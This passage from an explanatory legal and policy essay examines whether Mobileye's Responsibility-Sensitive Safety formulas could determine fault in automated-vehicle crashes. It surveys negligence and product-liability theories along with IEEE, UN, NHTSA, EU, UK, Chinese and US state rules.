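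The line between sensing and planning can also be unclear. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on AI systems generally, discusses a crash in October 2023 in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi's software wrongly classified its own collision with her as a side collision, which looks like a sensing mistake. But Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct the software that controlled how they responded after a collision, which seems more like a planning mistake. Under Shashua's test, whether the company paid could depend on which kind of mistake it was.

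In Di and colleagues' model, a manufacturer takes care mainly by fitting better sensors, which make crashes less likely and less severe. If that is right, the RSS theorem leaves out much of what a careful manufacturer does, and a defence based on driving decisions alone would cover only part of the company's conduct.

### A careful driver in a defective car

A car can also obey RSS and still be defective if a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. RSS sets only a minimum for braking, so the alternative might be software that brakes slightly harder, which would have prevented the crash in the worked example. The duty to evade might require that harder braking, but it would not cover a poor camera or a badly chosen parameter.

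Sartor and colleagues, writing about automated vehicles in general, would hold a manufacturer liable if its system was defective or failed to meet standards and this contributed to the accident. They would also hold it liable whenever the system performed worse than a careful human would have in the same conditions. Compliance with RSS would help the manufacturer show that its system met standards, but would not settle whether the system was defective or performed worse than a careful human.

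Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, likewise treat negligent driving and compliance with industry standards as separate matters. They imagine a fleet that cuts pedestrian deaths by 90%, but where every remaining death happens because a car rolls through a stop sign. They use the example to criticise the statistical case for automated vehicles, as Mobileye also did, but it counts against a formula too, because a good result on one measure does not excuse a particular danger that the company could have removed.

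The problem is greater under strict liability, because the manufacturer pays however well its car drove. RSS would no longer decide whether the injured person had a claim. It could still help to show that the person was partly at fault, where the law allows that defence, or help two companies divide the damages between them.

Mobileye's position would be stronger if the law treated the software as a driver. William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, the engineer who analysed the RSS formula, have proposed this for automated vehicles in general. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* suggests that courts recognise a fictional "Computer Driver" that can be negligent in the ordinary way. *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023), a blog post announcing three of their papers, argues that product liability should keep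 its usual role but should not be the only remedy for everyday crashes. *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023) adds that treating the software as a driver would leave liability to the American states, instead of passing it to the federal government along with equipment regulation.

Koopman and Widen would have a judge or jury compare the Computer Driver with an attentive, unimpaired human in similar circumstances. RSS calculations would be useful to the court because it would be judging how the car drove. But a car that followed every formula and still drove worse than that human would be negligent.

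Robert Rabin, the Stanford law professor who proposed a compensation fund with Kenneth Abraham, says in Stanford Law School's *Fully Autonomous Vehicles Hit the Streets* (2023) that judges and juries are poorly equipped to assess the design of software that keeps changing through machine learning. A published formula would make part of their job easier. Rabin prefers no-fault compensation, which would relieve them of that job and leave RSS with little role in deciding who gets paid. Only legislatures can choose between fault and no-fault systems, and testing the formulas cannot settle that choice.

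### Compliance as evidence

Courts could use RSS more modestly, as evidence. Hasuo writes that showing that a car complied with the rules is "a strong evidence of acting responsibly". Elsewhere in the paper he goes further and says that a vehicle is not responsible for an accident as long as it respects the five principles behind RSS. He presents this as an answer to manufacturers' fear of unexpected liability.

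Hasuo's own account supports the weaker claim better. He distinguishes the five informal principles of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety from the mathematical rules that engineers write for each kind of traffic situation. For a car following another in a single lane, he proves that the rule prevents a collision if the car in front behaves as assumed. He then argues that a car obeying the rule also respects the five principles, but admits that this is not a theorem, because nobody has defined the principles formally. A court would also have to accept that the principles amount to reasonable care. The rules cover only some situations, and Hasuo expects that writing a complete set will take enormous effort.

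Courts could treat compliance as evidence, much as they already treat the Highway Code and industry custom. In the lane-change case, the manufacturer could show that its car left 60 metres when the formula required 53. The injured man could reply that the road was wet or that the car had not signalled, and the jury would weigh both sides' evidence. Hasuo also suggests scoring a car by how far its gap exceeded or fell short of the safe distance. A jury dividing fault by percentage might find the score useful, but nobody has shown how to convert metres into percentages of fault.

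A formula is also easier to revise if it serves as evidence of fault than if it defines fault. In the article excerpted in Stanford CIS's *How do you define “safe driving” in terms a machine can understand?*, Walker Smith welcomed the proposals from Mobileye and Voyage, a self-driving start-up, but warned that it was too soon for regulators to "calcify dynamic conversations that are fundamentally technical in nature". The history of RSS supports his warning. Within fourteen months of publishing the model, Mobileye had reversed its rule on pedestrians who step out against a red light, and a year later Koopman and colleagues reported the missing case in the following-distance formula. If a legislature had enacted the 2017 version as the definition of fault, courts would have had to apply it until the legislature amended it.

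## What regulators and standards bodies did with the proposal

None of the main US, British, EU or UN laws and regulations on automated driving makes RSS a rule of liability. Officials and engineers have treated it as a way to design or test driving software, and its owners eventually asked for it to be used that way too.

### A request for safety tests

In 2017 Mobileye wanted regulators to set the parameters, and so settle in advance who would be to blame for a crash. Its parent company, Intel, made a different request in February 2020, urging the US House of Representatives to include "safety assurance" for driving decisions in any law on automated vehicles. Intel offered RSS as a model for measuring whether a car drove safely. It wanted a deterministic model, which always produces the same result for the same situation, rather than a probabilistic one. It also wanted manufacturers to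 keep certifying their own cars, and Congress to give the first exemptions from existing vehicle standards to fleets that sell rides.

Intel did not mention liability in its submission. The omission may be tactful, but it also fits the American system, in which Congress regulates vehicle safety and the states mostly decide who pays for accidents. Intel also suggested that RSS could be used to count how often cars got into dangerous situations. A regulator could use these statistics without deciding who was at fault.

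### The American notice of 2020

In December 2020, NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, published a notice asking for comments on a safety framework for automated driving (NHTSA, 2020). The notice briefly described RSS among other outside proposals, such as the chip maker Nvidia's Safety Force Field and a paper on safe design by eleven companies, including Intel. NHTSA summarized RSS as combining common-sense driving rules "in a way that minimizes the chance of causing a crash", but did not mention blame, which Mobileye had built the model around.

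NHTSA adopted none of the proposals. By law, a federal vehicle standard must be practicable and objective, so that repeating a test gives the same result. NHTSA had no mature automated cars on which to try a standard. It feared that a premature standard would measure the wrong thing and give people a false sense of security. It also divided automated driving into sensing, perception, planning and control. RSS deals mainly with planning, so it could have formed only part of a standard.

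The agency was working on its own measure, the Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric, which calculates whether a crash could follow if the car under test made the best possible choices and everyone around it made the worst. RSS assumes that other drivers misbehave only within limits, so the federal metric could flag a situation that RSS treats as safe. The federal metric does not determine who is at fault.

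The notice did not lead to a rule. In May 2024, NHTSA (2024) told Congress that it was still analysing the comments and considering what to do next. A later report to Congress, NHTSA (2026), does not list the notice among the rulemakings that changed in the second half of 2025.

On 10 March 2026 NHTSA announced that it was starting work on performance requirements for automated driving. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes this work without mentioning RSS. NHTSA plans to identify "behavioral competencies" and an objective test for each, but the law firm Sidley reports in *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) that no proposed rule is imminent.

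NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants a manufacturer to be able to know "with certainty" whether its car complies, according to Bloomberg News' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026). Mobileye made a similar case for its formulas. But the incidents behind the rulemaking effort include robotaxis that drove through construction zones at speed, failed to stop for school buses and obstructed emergency crews. A safe-distance formula would do little to prevent these, because a car can keep a safe distance from the traffic ahead while driving past a stopped school bus.

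### What IEEE 2846 requires

Intel had more success with IEEE, a professional body for engineers that also writes technical standards. IEEE put Intel in charge of a working group on how automated cars make decisions, and Intel told Congress that RSS would be the starting point. The group published IEEE 2846-2022 in April 2022. The standard lists common situations, such as following another vehicle or approaching a junction where a bus blocks the view. For each one, it sets out the assumptions about other road users that developers must consider when they build a safety model, which may be RSS or another model.

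The near-final draft of the standard gives no numerical values for these assumptions. Slides on the draft (IEEE, 2022) show that a developer whose car follows another must assume a maximum for how hard the front vehicle will brake, but the draft writes this maximum as a symbol and leaves the developer to choose the value. It does the same for response times, speeds and sideways movement. The limits should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the draft defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". Read literally, this includes very rare behaviour, as long as someone has measured how often it occurs, and a court would not expect a reasonable driver to guard against all of it.

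The working group also reviewed 30 technical documents for figures that developers might use. In one, pedestrians walked at an average of 1.5 metres per second. Another entry gives a maximum of 12.4 metres per second for someone running across a junction, which is about Usain Bolt's top speed. Developers have to pick a figure between the two.

The choice can change who is to blame. IEEE's slides quote a German regulation under which developers may assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², while the earlier worked case used 8 m/s². IEEE 2846 does not rule out either figure. If the rules require the rear car to brake at 6 m/s², replacing 8 with 10 in the RSS formula raises the safe gap from about 53 metres to about 61. The car that cut in at 60 metres, which was not at fault in the earlier case, is then responsible for the crash under the basic RSS rules.

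IEEE's working group has since published separate guidance, IEEE 3321-2024, on how to find suitable values. The 2022 standard excludes perception errors, and the group warns that following it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A manufacturer could still use compliance in court as evidence of a careful design process. Compliance would show that the engineers had considered the behaviour their industry thought foreseeable, but the other side could challenge every value they chose.

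Some elements of RSS remain in the optional part of the draft, which lists features that safety models may share, including that a model "defines proper responses" and "differentiates between initiator and responder". Distinguishing the initiator from the responder comes close to assigning blame, but the draft does not require developers to do it.

### A Chinese industry standard

By Mobileye's account, a Chinese standard follows RSS much more closely. Mobileye says on its website that technical requirement 0116-2019, from the China ITS Industry Alliance, bases its definitions of minimum safe distance, dangerous situations and proper responses on RSS. The alliance is an industry association, so Mobileye overstates its role by calling it "the standards body" for the world's largest car market. Standards of this kind are voluntary in China unless a regulation or contract makes them binding.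 As Mobileye describes it, the standard concerns safe planning and does not cover who pays after a crash. A manufacturer could cite it to show that its software followed a recognised industry method.

### The human driver in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 has more legal force, because countries that apply it, including Japan and the members of the European Union, use it to approve vehicles for sale. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads without the driver's help. It took effect in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

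The regulation includes a model of a competent and careful human driver. Roughly, the automated system must avoid a crash if this driver could have avoided it. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach full braking at 0.774g.

The worked case shows how far this differs from a test of blame. At 25 m/s, a driver with those reactions needs about 77 metres to stop. The rear car had 99 metres, so the model driver would have stopped with more than 20 metres to spare. If RSS requires the rear car to brake at only 4 m/s², the car that cut in is at fault under its basic rules, but an approval authority would still want to know why the rear car did not stop in time.

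A later version of the regulation added a second model driver, who brakes gently before the situation becomes critical. This model differs from RSS but similarly calculates a safe distance from reaction time and braking rates. Both models help authorities approve vehicles, and neither determines who compensates a victim. A vehicle that complies with RSS must still meet the regulation's own requirements, though a manufacturer could use the RSS formulas to design a system that meets them.

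### The new UN rules for driverless cars

On 24 June 2026 the United States, China, Japan and Europe voted for UN rules on fully driverless vehicles. Under the rules, a manufacturer presents a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its vehicle is safe enough to sell. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts the draft rules' use of this approach with setting a single measure of performance. UN meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs describe the drafts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring on the road than on pass/fail tests.

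A manufacturer could use RSS in a safety case as evidence that the car plans its movements sensibly. The manufacturer would still have to cover sensing, software faults and everything else.

The draft also required a car to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American car industry group, objected that the draft gave no objective criteria for measuring this. Mobileye had offered RSS to remove this kind of vagueness. The car makers could have asked the UN to write such a formula into the rules, but they would have had to agree on the numbers in it.

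### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", nearly the same phrase as in the UN draft. The government began consulting on the principles in June 2025. It also said then that it would allow pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026 and bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. A company could use RSS results to support its application for authorisation, but the "careful and competent" standard is for allowing vehicles onto the road and does not decide injury claims.

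Britain's main law on compensation for accidents caused by automated vehicles is still the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, who does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, possibly the manufacturer. RSS could matter in that recovery claim, or earlier if the insurer argues that the victim was partly at fault or that the other car caused the accident.

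The European Union's Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take relevant safety requirements into account, so a manufacturer could offer RSS compliance as evidence that its car was safe enough.

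Under the EU Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A manufacturer that obeys the rules gets no matching presumption in its favour. The Directive does excuse a defect that results from complying with legal requirements, but a company that followed RSS could use this defence only if the law had required it to use the RSS formulas.

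The Directive also makes the formulas less useful for shifting blame to others. When a defective automated car and a careless human driver together injure a passenger, the manufacturer owes the passenger full compensation, even if RSS assigns most of the responsibility to the driver. The manufacturer may later recover part of the money from that driver, and the RSS calculation might help it do so. Courts can reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, so the formulas would be more useful against a claim by the driver.

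Judges can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it doesn't. That should make it harder for a manufacturer to rely on a log of its car's decisions while withholding the camera recordings.

### China's draft traffic law

In August 2026, *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law* (Huang, 2026) reported that China was moving to make the car maker responsible for crashes and traffic violations while a Level 3 system is active. Level 3 cars drive themselves but can ask the person in the driving seat to take over. Under a rule like this, whether the car maker or its customer was responsible would depend on whether the system was switched on, not on RSS. The car maker might still use the RSS formulas to argue that another road user had caused the crash, if the final law allows that argument.

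### The United States

Congress has not passed a national law on automated driving. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes a long series of bills that would have adjusted vehicle standards, changed the rules on exemptions or funded deployment. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) still lists a federal framework among the proposals before Congress. In 2026 NHTSA withdrew its plan for AV STEP, a voluntary federal programme for overseeing automated vehicles.

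Even if NHTSA wrote RSS into a federal standard, manufacturers would not automatically have a complete defence. The federal Safety Act provides that complying with a standard does not exempt anyone from liability at common law, including negligence. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court nonetheless blocked a claim that Honda should have fitted an airbag, because the federal standard had deliberately left manufacturers a choice of safety devices. To rely on *Geier*, a manufacturer would have to persuade a court that NHTSA deliberately chose the RSS distances to balance safety against traffic flow, and that a jury demanding longer gaps would upset that balance. If the distances were only a minimum, the argument would probably fail.

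The states have mostly dealt with traffic offences. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator when assessing compliance with traffic laws. In either state, a company might cite RSS to explain why its car crossed a solid line to avoid a collision, but following the RSS formulas does not by itself excuse an offence.

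A 2016 Michigan law comes closest to addressing the question RSS was designed to answer. A manufacturer that runs an on-demand fleet under the state's programme must assume liability for each incident in which the automated driving system "is at fault", subject to Michigan's no-fault insurance rules. The provision does not specify how to determine fault. A manufacturer could propose RSS as the method, but a court would be free to reject it.

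### Mobileye as an operator

Mobileye's own safety policy now requires more than blameless planning. In their November 2024 post, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that a self-driving system should do more than match the human failure rate, which also covers sensing errors, because the human average includes people who drive drunk or while texting. They say the system should also meet the duty of care that drivers have to avoid reckless behaviour. The post does not mention RSS by name.

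The company will soon have more at stake in how courts apply that duty. For 25 years it sold cameras, chips and software to car makers, but on 16 June 2026 it announced that it would run its own robotaxi service in an American city from 2027 (Popa, 2026, *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*). Operating the service would make Mobileye an obvious defendant, both for how the software drove and for decisions such as where to send the cars and when to take them off the road. When it was only a supplier, it could expect many injured people to sue the car maker or the fleet operator first.

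Robotaxi passengers may also be entitled to more than ordinary care. California and several other states hold businesses that carry passengers for payment to a higher standard, which in California is "the utmost care". RSS is designed to meet only the standard of ordinary care, so a passenger hurt in a robotaxi that braked exactly as hard as the formulas required could argue that it should have braked harder.
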